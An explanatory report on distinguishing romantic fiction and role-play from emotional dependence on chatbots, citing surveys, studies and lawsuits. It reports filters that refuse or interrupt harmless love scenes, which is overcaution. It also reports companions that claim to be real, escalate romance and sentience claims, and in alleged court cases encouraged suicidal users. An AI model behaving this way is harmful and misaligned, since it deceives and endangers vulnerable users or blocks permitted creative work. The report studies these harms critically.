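# Telling Romantic Fiction Apart from Emotional Dependence on a Chatbot

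## Romantic writing, role-play and companionship with chatbots

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. ELIZA, built in the 1960s, and many of its successors used replies that programmers had written in advance. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which compose each reply from the preceding text, so they can take part in almost any kind of writing, including love stories. Some people draft romance novels with them, and some act out love scenes in which the model plays the other part. Others talk to a chatbot as they would to a partner, and a few come to depend on it.

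Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that people were co-writing stories and improvising scenes in text on LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord long before language models could join in. A chatbot is a newer kind of co-author, one that replies at any hour and as tenderly as the scene requires. Character.AI, the platform they studied, has over 20 million active users and lets them publish characters for others to talk to. Replika gives each user a single companion to customise. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive the same kinds of messages alongside requests for help with recipes and spreadsheets.

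A model that receives a declaration of love has to determine whether the user is writing a story or growing dependent on the chatbot, and the text can be nearly identical in both cases.

### One line in four settings

Take an invented line, "Don't leave me tonight".

A novelist pastes in a chapter set in wartime Lisbon and asks for help with the dialogue. The heroine, Inês, says the line to a courier who has a boat to catch. The novelist's comments that the courier is too polite and that the second paragraph should be cut make it clear that the novelist is writing about Inês, not speaking as her.

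The same user might prefer to play the scene as role-play, a form of interactive fiction in which the user and the model each speak as a character. The user now types the line as Inês, and the model answers as the courier. Without quotation marks or an editorial request, only the story so far shows that the words are Inês's. Both the manuscript and the played scene rely on a fictional frame, the shared understanding, stated or implied, that the words belong to a story and that the speaker does not mean them as his or her own. The user may sometimes step outside the scene to direct or correct it, using what role-players call an out-of-character message.

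In another case, the user has talked to "Tom" most evenings since the spring. Tom is a persona, a named personality that the model keeps up. The courier is also a persona, but he lasts only as long as the scene, whereas Tom has no set ending. A companion chatbot is one that someone designs or uses for a continuing social or romantic bond like this. When the user types "Don't leave me tonight" to Tom at midnight, the line isn't part of a story, and the person who wants company may well be the user. That may be so even if the user knows that Tom is invented. One man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but added, "I still feel that she exists."

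Finally, a user spends an hour describing a breakup to a general-purpose assistant, with no persona or story, and then types the line. The words appear sincere, and the user is addressing the software itself.

These settings bear on whether the words are fiction, but whether the user is dependent is a separate question. The novelist may have stopped seeing friends to spend every evening with a chatbot that is always available to edit the book. The person with the broken relationship may be having one bad night and will call a sister in the morning.

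People also combine different uses of a chatbot or move between them. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that about half of the Replika users brought practical tasks such as writing help into a relationship that was mainly emotional. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, which was not what the person had come for.

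### Reliance and overreliance

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort and help in managing feelings. It can be as harmless as rereading a favourite novel after a bad day. In May 2026, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed US adults nationally who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these adults, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset, but only 11% said they would generally rather talk to AI than to friends or family. Based on these answers, many people who rely on AI emotionally seem to have ordinary social lives.

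Emotional overreliance, here also called dependence, is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, draws a similar line. Its concern is exclusive attachment that causes harm outside the conversation, to the user's real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

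*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rates Claude conversations on separate scales for attachment and reliance, each running from none to severe. A mildly attached user enjoys a pleasant routine and keeps an independent sense of self-worth, while a severely attached user's identity is bound up with the AI, as in the sample phrase "I don't know who I am without you". The reliance scale measures functioning, and runs from habitual checking to being unable to get through the day without the chatbot. Separate scales make sense because someone can be fond of a persona and function well without it. The sample phrases also show why romantic fiction is hard to tell apart from dependence, because Inês could say any of them to the courier.

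### What the model has to go on

A model has access to the user only through the text, speech or images it receives. This input includes the system prompt, which contains instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation and that the user usually can't see. On character platforms, ordinary users write much of the equivalent. Kieserman and colleagues describe how the creator of a Character.AI bot must supply a name and a greeting and may add a description and a longer definition, all of which the platform feeds to the language model. An instruction to play a devoted boyfriend sets the model's role but doesn't show whether the user wants a story or a boyfriend.

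The current conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, is the richest evidence. It is normally enough for the manuscript, since the user has said what the text is for. A role-played scene may have started from a premise agreed several hundred messages ago, while Tom's conversation may never have had one.

Some products also carry memory from one chat to the next. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), another interview study, one participant said that memory let a companion predict the causes of the user's anxiety. Memory could in principle show a model that the same user has come back every night for a month. But a stored note that the user "is afraid of being abandoned" might actually describe Inês, and if the note has lost its context, the model cannot determine which of them it describes.

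The model cannot directly observe the user's life, including whether the user slept, went to work or closed the laptop laughing. It learns of friends and family only when the user mentions them, and people often have no reason to. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and found that 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The remaining 78% may have been isolated, or the subject may never have come up.

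Researchers who work from transcripts face the same limit. Privacy rules confined Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. They measured the potential for harm because they could see little of the users' values and actions. In its summary of that research, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time, which is largely how dependence develops.

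### How common these uses are

Romance and companionship make up a small share of conversations with general assistants. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans (131,484 of about 4.5 million) were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which an emotional or psychological need led the user to seek advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. The last figure partly reflects Claude's training, since Anthropic trains it to discourage such role-play. The analysis excluded content creation, so it doesn't count novelists who use Claude to write romantic fiction.

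In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users can exceed the share of messages because one such conversation is enough to count a person for the week, even if most of their messages concern something else. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the user base at more than 1 billion in August 2026, but multiplying that total by the 2025 rate would be a mistake because OpenAI had by then changed how the model responds to attachment.

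Anthropic measured attachment more recently, in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe attachment in roughly 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500. Mild forms of each appeared in about 1 in 150. These rates are per conversation, so a single user who returns every night can account for many of the cases, and the rates cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rate per user.

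Broader categories give larger numbers. A study of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI released in September 2025 put games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. This category included users who treated the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Relationships and personal reflection made up another 1.9%, the United Nations University reported. By June 2026, "self-expression", which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, had reached 9% of ChatGPT messages, more than double its share in August 2024, according to OpenAI data in Newsday. The category is too broad to show how much of this growth is romantic. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that people sought guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations, and 12% of those concerned relationships, but these people were asking for advice about their lives rather than seeking a companion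 in Claude.

Surveys, which count people instead of messages, give even higher figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Elon University found in May 2026 that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months, though the list of purposes included entertainment. Within that group, 17% had role-played scenarios they might face and 9% had used AI for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users. Nineteen per cent had given their bot a name. These results don't conflict with the companies' small percentages, because a person who tried romantic chat once in six months counts fully in a survey but barely affects the figures from a week of logs.

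Intimate role-play is much more common on platforms people visit for characters than on general assistants. Kieserman and colleagues collected bot descriptions from Character.AI between April and August 2025 and found that 63% of the 1,468 most popular bots set up an intimate relationship with the user, as did 51% of a random sample of 1,000. These descriptions show what the bots' creators wrote, not how the conversations went. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of different models, and estimated that role-play made up about 52% of the text that openly downloadable models processed there in mid-2025. This category includes role-playing games and adult content, and because the figure measures volume of text, a few users who write very long scenes can inflate it. Even so, a line like "Don't leave me tonight"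 appears among far more role-play on a character platform than on a general assistant.

### Two errors and whom they harm

A model that tries to tell fiction from dependence can make two kinds of error. One is a false positive, in which it wrongly flags a fiction writer as dependent. The user writes Inês's line and, instead of the courier's answer, gets a paragraph about the value of human connection or a refusal to continue. This breaks the scene and shows the writer that the software has treated the story as a symptom. Character.AI users already face similar interruptions from filters that target sexual content. One Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues complained of being blocked for "super mild behavior like cuddling or kissing". Beyond causing annoyance, an interruption could take away something that helps the user. Another user in the same study role-played situations that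 had previously set off mental health episodes, and called the practice an important part of recovery.

A false negative occurs when the system misses a dependent user. The model mistakes the midnight message to Tom for a scene and feeds the attachment by promising to stay and professing love. Some companion products go further, even when no plot prompts them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, many participants reported companions that insisted they were real; one wrote to a user that its existence "was simply the truth". Others assured users that their love was authentic. A reader of fiction would recognise these as stock lines, but a person already organising their life around the chatbot may take them as reasons to continue.

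The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who took his own life in 2025. In a 2026 lawsuit reported by Newsday, his father alleged that Gavalas had developed a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot, and that it suggested the two could meet if he killed himself. Google has denied responsibility in court filings. When emotional dependence is missed, most of the harm is probably slower and much harder to notice. Among the personal and social users in Elon University's May 2026 survey, 15% said their bot sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality, and 6% said it sometimes discouraged them from talking with other people.

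## How a romance can be fiction and attachment at once

Readers cry over characters they know are fictional, so a user who weeps when a chatbot character says goodbye may simply be absorbed in the scene. The same user may also have come to need the character. Philosophers, broadcasting researchers and live role-players all had accounts of such feelings before chatbots could sustain a long conversation, and those accounts make it easier to see what chatbots have changed.

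### Feeling for people who aren't there

The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), explained fiction by comparing it to children's games. When children play doctor, a cup can become a stethoscope. The cup is a prop, an object that determines what is true in the game, and anyone who joins in accepts the game's rules. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots by first considering novels, which are also props. Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it true in the story that Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader who denied this would no longer be playing the game.

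Walton's best-known example is a man called Charles, who watches a horror film in which a green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his seat, but he doesn't run out of the cinema or call the police. Walton called this state quasi-fear. Charles really feels something, because he imagines that the slime threatens him even though he doesn't believe it. Some philosophers object to the "quasi" and think that people have ordinary, perhaps irrational, emotions about fiction. Either way, an audience can feel a great deal without believing the story. The best sign that Charles is only imagining the danger is that he stays in his seat, but a chatbot has very little access to what its user does after closing the app.

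In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described the one-sided bonds that audiences form with real people, in this case radio and television hosts who chat to them as if to a friend. They called this para-social interaction (now usually "parasocial"). A viewer comes to feel that she knows the host, who has never heard of her, controls the whole exchange and can't adapt it to her. One of their examples, the American radio programme *Lonesome Gal*, consisted of a woman murmuring endearments to an imagined male listener, and men wrote in to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl considered a parasocial bond pathological only when it replaced a person's own social life and defied reality. AI companies now draw a similar line between reliance and overreliance.

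In live-action role-playing games, people act out characters in person, sometimes for days. Players use the word "bleed", which the game designer Emily Care Boss introduced in 2007, for feelings that cross between player and character in either direction. A player in the middle of a divorce may bring unplanned fury to a quarrel between characters, and two players whose characters fall in love may still feel something for each other the next morning. Many players want some bleed, and some designers write games to produce it. They also use customs to contain it, such as a fixed end, an agreed signal for stopping and a conversation afterwards in which people speak as themselves again. Another term, "alibi", refers to the licence a role gives someone to do or say things and attribute them to the character, so that a shy person, for example, can declare love during a game and disown it afterwards.

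### When the character answers

Walton's props stay as their makers left them, and no reader can warn Myshkin of what is coming. Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot's text is also a prop, but one that changes with whatever the user types, so the user and the model make up the fictional facts together. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She specified his temperament and told him about her sexual fantasies, and the model turned one of these real desires into plot by giving Leo two other lovers. Something similar could happen in the wartime Lisbon scene if the courier asks Inês what she fears most and the user gives an answer that is true of both Inês and the user.

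A chatbot also does not meet Horton and Wohl's conditions for a parasocial bond, since it answers the individual user and may remember last week's conversation. Researchers disagree about whether the term "parasocial" still fits. Some keep it because the software has no experience or independent agency, so the feeling is still one-sided. Others find it too narrow for a partner that can change the course of the exchange.

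*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives three reasons why such a bond seems mutual. A companion's replies fit what the user has just said, repeated conversations build up a shared history, and a stable name, voice and set of preferences give the impression that someone is there. Current companion chatbots can do all of this at once, unlike a film character, which may seem like someone but can't reply, or ELIZA, which could reply but had no lasting history with anyone. These chatbots can also move between friend, carer and lover within an evening.

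The account rests on posts that teenagers probably wrote. The researchers began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, used a language model to judge which posters were likely to be 13 to 17, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Some of the teenagers described effects familiar to live role-players. Several noticed their own personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played, which the researchers call identity bleed. One sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in life or in a chat. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, while knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. The study shows that these effects can happen to young users, but not how often, because the keyword filter favoured posts that paired attachment with distress or impairment and nobody checked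 the posters' ages.

The chatbot's replies may also make the exchange more emotional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 users who had all come to treat the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Both kinds of reply would fit a fictional love scene, but these 19 users, who are an extreme group, took them as statements about the software itself.

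Chatbot fiction often lacks the clear stopping points of live role-play, which ends when the organiser calls time, or of a novel, which has chapters. Voinea and colleagues call it "leaky" because so little in its design marks where the story stops. The chat window usually looks like the one people use to text their friends, the conversation can continue at dinner or at work, and the character can comment on the user's real day. The researchers suspect that commercial incentives explain much of this. The user has to keep the story separate from real life with little help from the product.

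### Romance as interactive fiction

On one reading, a chatbot romance is still romantic fiction, and the people taking part know that. Kieserman and colleagues, who have the most evidence for this, analysed 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities as well as the 2,468 bot descriptions. They found two main uses, intimate role-play and exploring stories, and much of what they read resembled paperback romances. Of the popular bots, 26% set up unequal power between user and character, as between a boss and an assistant. Eight per cent involved the mafia or another criminal organisation, and 39% borrowed a character from an existing game, show or book.

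Some of the alarming devotion comes from the characters' written descriptions. The researchers found an unhealthy attachment in 18% of popular descriptions, often the character's obsession with the user. One creator's notes included "Will kill for you" and, a little later, "Clingy". A bot with these instructions will sound possessive from its first message. Many of the most popular bots also begin with a situation, such as a kidnapping or a class project with the school bully, and the story has no obvious reason to continue once that situation is resolved. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, an account of the study from the researchers' own university, quotes Kieserman saying the bots seem "more similar to fan fiction, rather than as a replacement for companionship".

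Users often describe themselves as authors. One of the Reddit users had always loved writing and enjoyed it more with a chatbot, because the characters' replies were surprising but could be corrected. Even people who call a chatbot their partner may see the relationship as fiction. A woman whom Voinea and colleagues cite compared hers to "reading romance books", which people enjoy while knowing that they aren't true. Ayrin said that she didn't believe Leo was real, though "the effects that he has on my life are real". The main attraction of Walton's theory as an account of chatbot romance is that it allows for strong feelings like Ayrin's without requiring that Leo has a mind or that she is deluded.

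Kieserman's data only partly support the argument, however, since they don't include the conversations themselves. The researchers also defined intimate role-play as simulating a personal connection with a character, which fairly describes what companion users do. One person in their Reddit sample used the bots to experience "being loved or taken care of by a significant other", which had never happened to them in life. Wanting that experience is a reason to read romances as well as a reason to want a partner.

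### Fiction as a cover for a relationship

The opposing reading starts from what people do away from the keyboard. Unlike Charles, who stayed in his seat, some chatbot users act on the romance, for example by buying rings. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. One member had held "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding" and wore rings for two companions. The member described the wedding as role-play, but wore the rings in daily life and valued the validation they gave.

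Many of these relationships didn't begin as stories. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had developed unintentionally out of practical use, compared with 6.5% in which the user had set out to find a companion. Far more posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system (36.7%) than with a bot on Character.AI (2.6%), although users of character platforms may post elsewhere. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman who first used AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She hadn't meant to create a companion in Claude. "It just kind of happened," she said. Her companion, Teddy, now has a strong jaw and brown eyes, but these invented details were added to a bond that grew out of ordinary conversation.

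If the attachment comes first, a user can hide it behind a story. Someone who would be embarrassed to ask a chatbot for comfort can have a character ask for it. One of the teenagers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues found it easier to describe real panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone. This needn't be unhealthy, since therapists and novelists have long used the same indirection, but it means that a fictional frame is weak evidence that the user's own feelings aren't involved.

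Knowing that the companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment either. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly questioned a companion called Wren about the code and probabilities behind his answers. The member wrote that this "keeps me grounded", but it had also made the feelings stronger. When companies alter their products, some users react as if they had lost someone. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the clinical literature, describes grief, anger and distress among Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Readers also mourn the end of a series, but they can reread the books, whereas Replika users had lost the character's side of the conversation. Harvard D3 describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while users of a general-purpose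 assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

The findings can't show how often a story turns into a bond, because a community devoted to AI partners will naturally contain people who regard their chatbots as partners, and the posts with the most votes are the ones its members liked best. The percentages are also uncertain. A language model labelled the posts, and when the researchers repeated the task with a second model, the two agreed only moderately.

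*Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance* (Ebner and Szczuka, 2025) reports results that could support both the fiction and the attachment readings. Ebner and Szczuka surveyed 92 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and looked for traits that predicted how intense the relationship was. Romantic fantasy explained the most variance. A tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot and an avoidant attachment style (discomfort with closeness) also contributed, but loneliness was not a significant predictor. The most involved users therefore seem to be the most imaginative and not necessarily the loneliest, which fits the fiction reading, but their fantasy predicted a more intense relationship, which fits attachment. In 15 further interviews, users described actively using fantasy to shape their interactions and also wanting the chatbot to feel as human as possible.

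People seem to build the bond partly through imagination, and if so, evidence of storytelling isn't evidence against attachment. A sample of 92 is too small to rule out a modest effect of loneliness, and the survey included only people who already had a chatbot partner, so it can't show why other people who love to fantasize never get one. Still, the results don't support a scale with fiction at one end and attachment at the other, because a person can be high on both.

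### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known legal case involves a chatbot modelled on a plainly fictional character, Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with that chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that they had released a dangerously designed product to children, that its characters presented themselves as real people, and that it had drawn her son into a sexualised relationship and a harmful dependence.

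Sewell's alleged attachment was to "Dany", a fictional character on Character.AI, which displayed a reminder that everything its characters say is made up. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Sewell knew Dany wasn't a person, but that he had withdrawn from friends and lost interest in things he used to enjoy. According to the complaint, in their last exchange Sewell suggested that he could come home to her, and the character urged him to. Those words would be unremarkable between lovers in a fantasy story, but Garcia's lawyers read them as being about his death.

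The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as it protects other expressive works. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No court has found that the chatbot caused Sewell's death, or decided how far the legal protection of fiction extends to a conversation with a fictional character.

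Voinea and colleagues argue that a company can't escape blame merely by calling its product fiction. A chatbot company can monitor conversations and change the character's behaviour while the story is going on, whereas Goethe couldn't watch people read *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel that people linked to a series of suicides, or revise their copies. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the company is morally responsible for harms it could reasonably foresee, even if it can't control every line.

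### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

So far this report has used "attachment" in its everyday sense, but psychologists use it more strictly. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Addiction is also narrower than heavy use. It involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm.

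By these standards, the evidence is thin. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies on robots, scripted chatbots and generative AI. They concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People's involvement varied widely, and researchers had often used clinical words for quite different experiences.

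The review wasn't exhaustive, it covered work only up to 2025, and the original records of its literature search had not survived. It also found no proof of addiction, but some users may be addicted without anyone having measured it properly yet. Still, examples of the loose labels it criticizes are easy to find in newer work.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. The model then assigned each companion a role and looked for signs of addiction in the user's account. In one post, a user had sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and distracted at work. The researchers cite this as an example of two signs of addiction, altered mood and preoccupation. The same details also describe an ordinary crush, so the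 researchers are right to caution that these signs are inferences from posts and not diagnoses.

Their comparison between roles is more useful than the absolute figures, because the same loose standard applied to every role. Romantic partners made up 31% of the interactions, second to friends at 36%. Interactions with romantic partners often showed altered mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of the user's life, meaning damage to offline relationships or personal goals, was more typical of companions that acted as coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If that pattern holds, romance is a poor indicator of harm, and a detector that looked for romantic language would flag many contented people and miss someone who could no longer make a decision without consulting a chatbot coach. The pattern might partly reflect what people choose to post, since a user may complain about a coach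 that failed to help but write fondly about a romantic partner that also failed to help.

### When the story is the thing someone can't stop

Someone can also lose control of a chatbot habit without being in love. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people mean when they say they are addicted. They searched Reddit for posts about compulsive chatbot use, and three coders classified 334 entries from 14 communities in which people reported the problem in themselves. They use "addiction" for what the users reported, without a clinical assessment.

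The most common type, with 125 entries, was escapist role-play, in which users became so immersed in fictional worlds that the rest of their lives suffered. Another 86 entries described pseudosocial companionship, in which users became emotionally attached to the chatbot as if it were a real person. Thirteen were about compulsively asking for information, and the remaining 110 had no assigned type. A sizeable group of people who describe themselves as addicted are therefore addicted to stories. The counts don't show that role-play is riskier than companionship, because they only cover people who chose to write about a problem.

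One user spent whole days entering prompts and reading about characters they had invented, while their schoolwork suffered. Others couldn't stop trying new plot ideas. A compulsive storyteller may not want the assistant's affection and may treat it purely as a machine for producing the next scene. The harm is lost sleep, missed classes and less time for everything else, as it might be with a video game. Kieserman's team found similar complaints among Character.AI users, some of whom posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more of use in a day.

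The symptoms differed somewhat between the types. Among role-play entries with any reported symptom, 66% included the activity dominating the user's thoughts, compared with 47% of companionship entries. Difficulty managing emotions was more common in the companionship group, at 36% compared with 17%. Conflict with work, school or other duties appeared in about a third of each group, though possibly for different reasons.

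Different things also seemed to help the two groups. Substitutes such as writing without AI, drawing, gaming or taking up a hobby seemed to suit the storytellers, and users called them helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Making real connections helped all four companionship users who mentioned it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but they fit the idea that the two groups were missing different things. They also suggest that advice to see more friends, which a chatbot might offer to both groups, would not address the problem of a person preoccupied with an unfinished story.

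The boundary between role-play and companionship is blurred. Shen and colleagues found loneliness in some of the role-play accounts, and assigned mixed cases to whichever type seemed primary. A user who expressed attachment to the chatbots but wrote mainly about weaving several characters into story arcs counted as an escapist role-player. Another person fell for a character from a television show, looked for chatbot versions of him and ended up in slow-burning romances that took up all their time. The coders classified this as role-play, but another reader could reasonably have called it companionship. The coders agreed well with one another, which shows that they applied the rule consistently, but the experiences they classified were still mixed.

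### Four combinations

Treating the fictional frame and dependence as separate questions gives the four combinations in the table below. Dependence here includes compulsive reliance on making stories as well as reliance on a companion, because both can damage a person's life. The examples are real people's accounts of themselves, though the researchers lightly reworded those in the Character.AI and addiction studies. A short post is better evidence that someone is struggling than that they are fine, so the left-hand column means only that the account gives no sign of dependence. Solin, the companion in the lower left, belongs to a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who has borderline personality disorder and finds talking to most people exhausting.

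| | No sign of dependence | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictional frame** | A writer uses Character.AI to get past writer's block and finds it a great tool for stories (Kieserman and colleagues). | A user spends all day prompting and reading about invented characters, and schoolwork suffers. The compulsion is to make stories, and the account mentions no bond with the assistant (Shen and colleagues). |
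| **No fictional frame** | A user enjoys talking to Solin and has more energy for human friends afterwards, but writes that "Solin isn't my life" (Pataranutaporn and colleagues). | A user logs in every day to talk to a bot as if in an actual relationship, and puts it ahead of more important things (Shen and colleagues). |

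## Signals in the conversation

A model can only infer which of these four combinations describes its user. It does so from signals, which are features of a conversation that are more common in one case than in another. The higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people in a relationship with a companion chatbot type "I love you", and that 80% of people playing a love scene do. Companion users are then only 1.125 times as likely (90 divided by 80) to type the words, which barely shifts the odds. If 20% of fiction writers but only 1% of other users typed "now do it from his point of view", that request would multiply the odds of fiction by 20.

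Signs of authorship help show whether there is a fictional frame, while signs of attachment help show what the user feels. Only some signs of attachment help show whether the user is dependent on the chatbot.

### Signs of authorship

The clearest sign of fiction is a request for a story, and language models can identify these requests accurately. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to find requests for fiction among 573,453 English-language conversations, and checked its labels against their own for a random sample of 300. Of the conversations the model flagged, 97% did ask for fiction (its precision), and it found 94% of all the fiction requests (its recall). About 34% of the conversations involved fiction, though the figure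 falls to 7.1% if each user is counted only once. The model used only the first three exchanges of each conversation, so its labels don't show whether the conversation changed later.

Third-person narration separates the user from the character. "Inês caught his sleeve" is about Inês, whoever typed it. But people sometimes describe their own troubles as someone else's, and much role-play is in the first person. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for interactive stories, includes a simulated player who writes in the first person and is instructed to behave like "a sincere player who is highly engaged". The benchmark's designers evidently regard first-person sincerity as ordinary play.

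Punctuation can help identify fiction. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which evaluates role-play, requires the model to put its characters' speech in quotation marks and their actions between asterisks, and many Character.AI greetings use a similar format. A user who types an embrace between asterisks to Tom, the companion from the earlier example, also follows this convention but may have no plot in mind.

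A cast of several characters suggests that the user is writing a story, since most people who want a partner want only one. Kieserman and colleagues found that creators of Character.AI bots often put a whole family or classroom into a single chatbot, although the platform is designed for one character per bot. But users can also find companionship in a cast. One Reddit user in the study bonded with parent-like characters and felt "a little healthier and more well" for it.

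Fiction writers also decide what happens next. One WildChat user asked for dozens of versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. The prompts specified a scarf from the market, a car out of control in a tunnel and the name of the school. It would be odd to give a partner such detailed plot directions. But companion users also plan events, including weddings, and many role-players direct very little. The simulated player in the interactive-story benchmark, for example, is supposed to follow the narrative and not try to break it.

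Out-of-character messages are better evidence than any of these, because they show the user treating the story as something to adjust from outside. Their absence is much weaker evidence, since it might reflect the product's rules rather than the user's state of mind. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a villain whose rules forbid it to acknowledge that the interaction is a game or to discuss out-of-character instructions. A user who writes out of character and gets a threat from the villain in reply may well stop doing so.

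A user who rewrites the model's lines is normally working as an author, for example by changing a courier's reply from "I must go" to "They'll shoot me if I stay". But some people also edit a companion's replies when it gets their name wrong or acts out of character. One Character.AI user reported teaching the model "how real relationships works", including that they aren't always happy. That user may have wanted more realistic fiction or a better romantic partner.

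The most reassuring sign is that the text is meant for other readers. If the user mentions a word limit, an editor or a fan-fiction site, somebody else is going to see the result. But plenty of fiction may never have another reader. Gupta and colleagues describe a possible "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and then reads it alone, although they don't know whether or how WildChat's users shared their stories.

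Repetition also doesn't show that a story has become a relationship. WildChat's most prolific fiction user started nearly the same scene thousands of times over several months, in which a video game character goes into labour among her friends. Gupta and colleagues calculated that users with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated an opening prompt about 42% of the time on average. Among the ten most prolific users, the rate was 85%. These users may have been dissatisfied with each version, or may have enjoyed seeing the scene end differently every time. Repetition on that scale could be a sign of a compulsion to make stories, which is different from emotional dependence on the chatbot.

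### Signs of attachment

A user who asks the assistant whether it gets lonely, outside any story, may be treating it as someone, but may just as easily be curious, polite or joking. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions to a change of model in ChatGPT, quotes a user who triggered a red warning, expected a ban and typed a dramatic "farewell, thank you for everything". Nothing happened, and the user described laughing about it with the chatbot, though the farewell looks like grief out of context. Role-play makes such messages harder to interpret, because "you" may refer to the character, the software or both, and the user may not have decided which.

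Disclosures about real life, such as a named manager, a diagnosis or an argument that morning, are a sign that the user is speaking as themselves and not only as a character. But writers borrow from their lives, and characters can have managers and diagnoses too. Shen and colleagues describe a user who coped with distressing real events by re-enacting them in role-play, which was still fiction even though the feelings were real. Disclosure is also weak evidence of dependence, because anyone who asks for advice about their marriage has to say something about it.

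A claim of exclusivity, such as "You're the only one who understands me", sounds more worrying but is also common in romance. Many of the Character.AI descriptions that Kieserman's team read made the user the sole object of the character's desire, and one included the question "would you be mine?" A user who answers such a character in kind is playing the role the story gives them. The claim is more informative if it refers to people outside the story. Inês can give up all other couriers without consequence, but a user who has told the chatbot something and hidden it from a husband has made a choice in real life.

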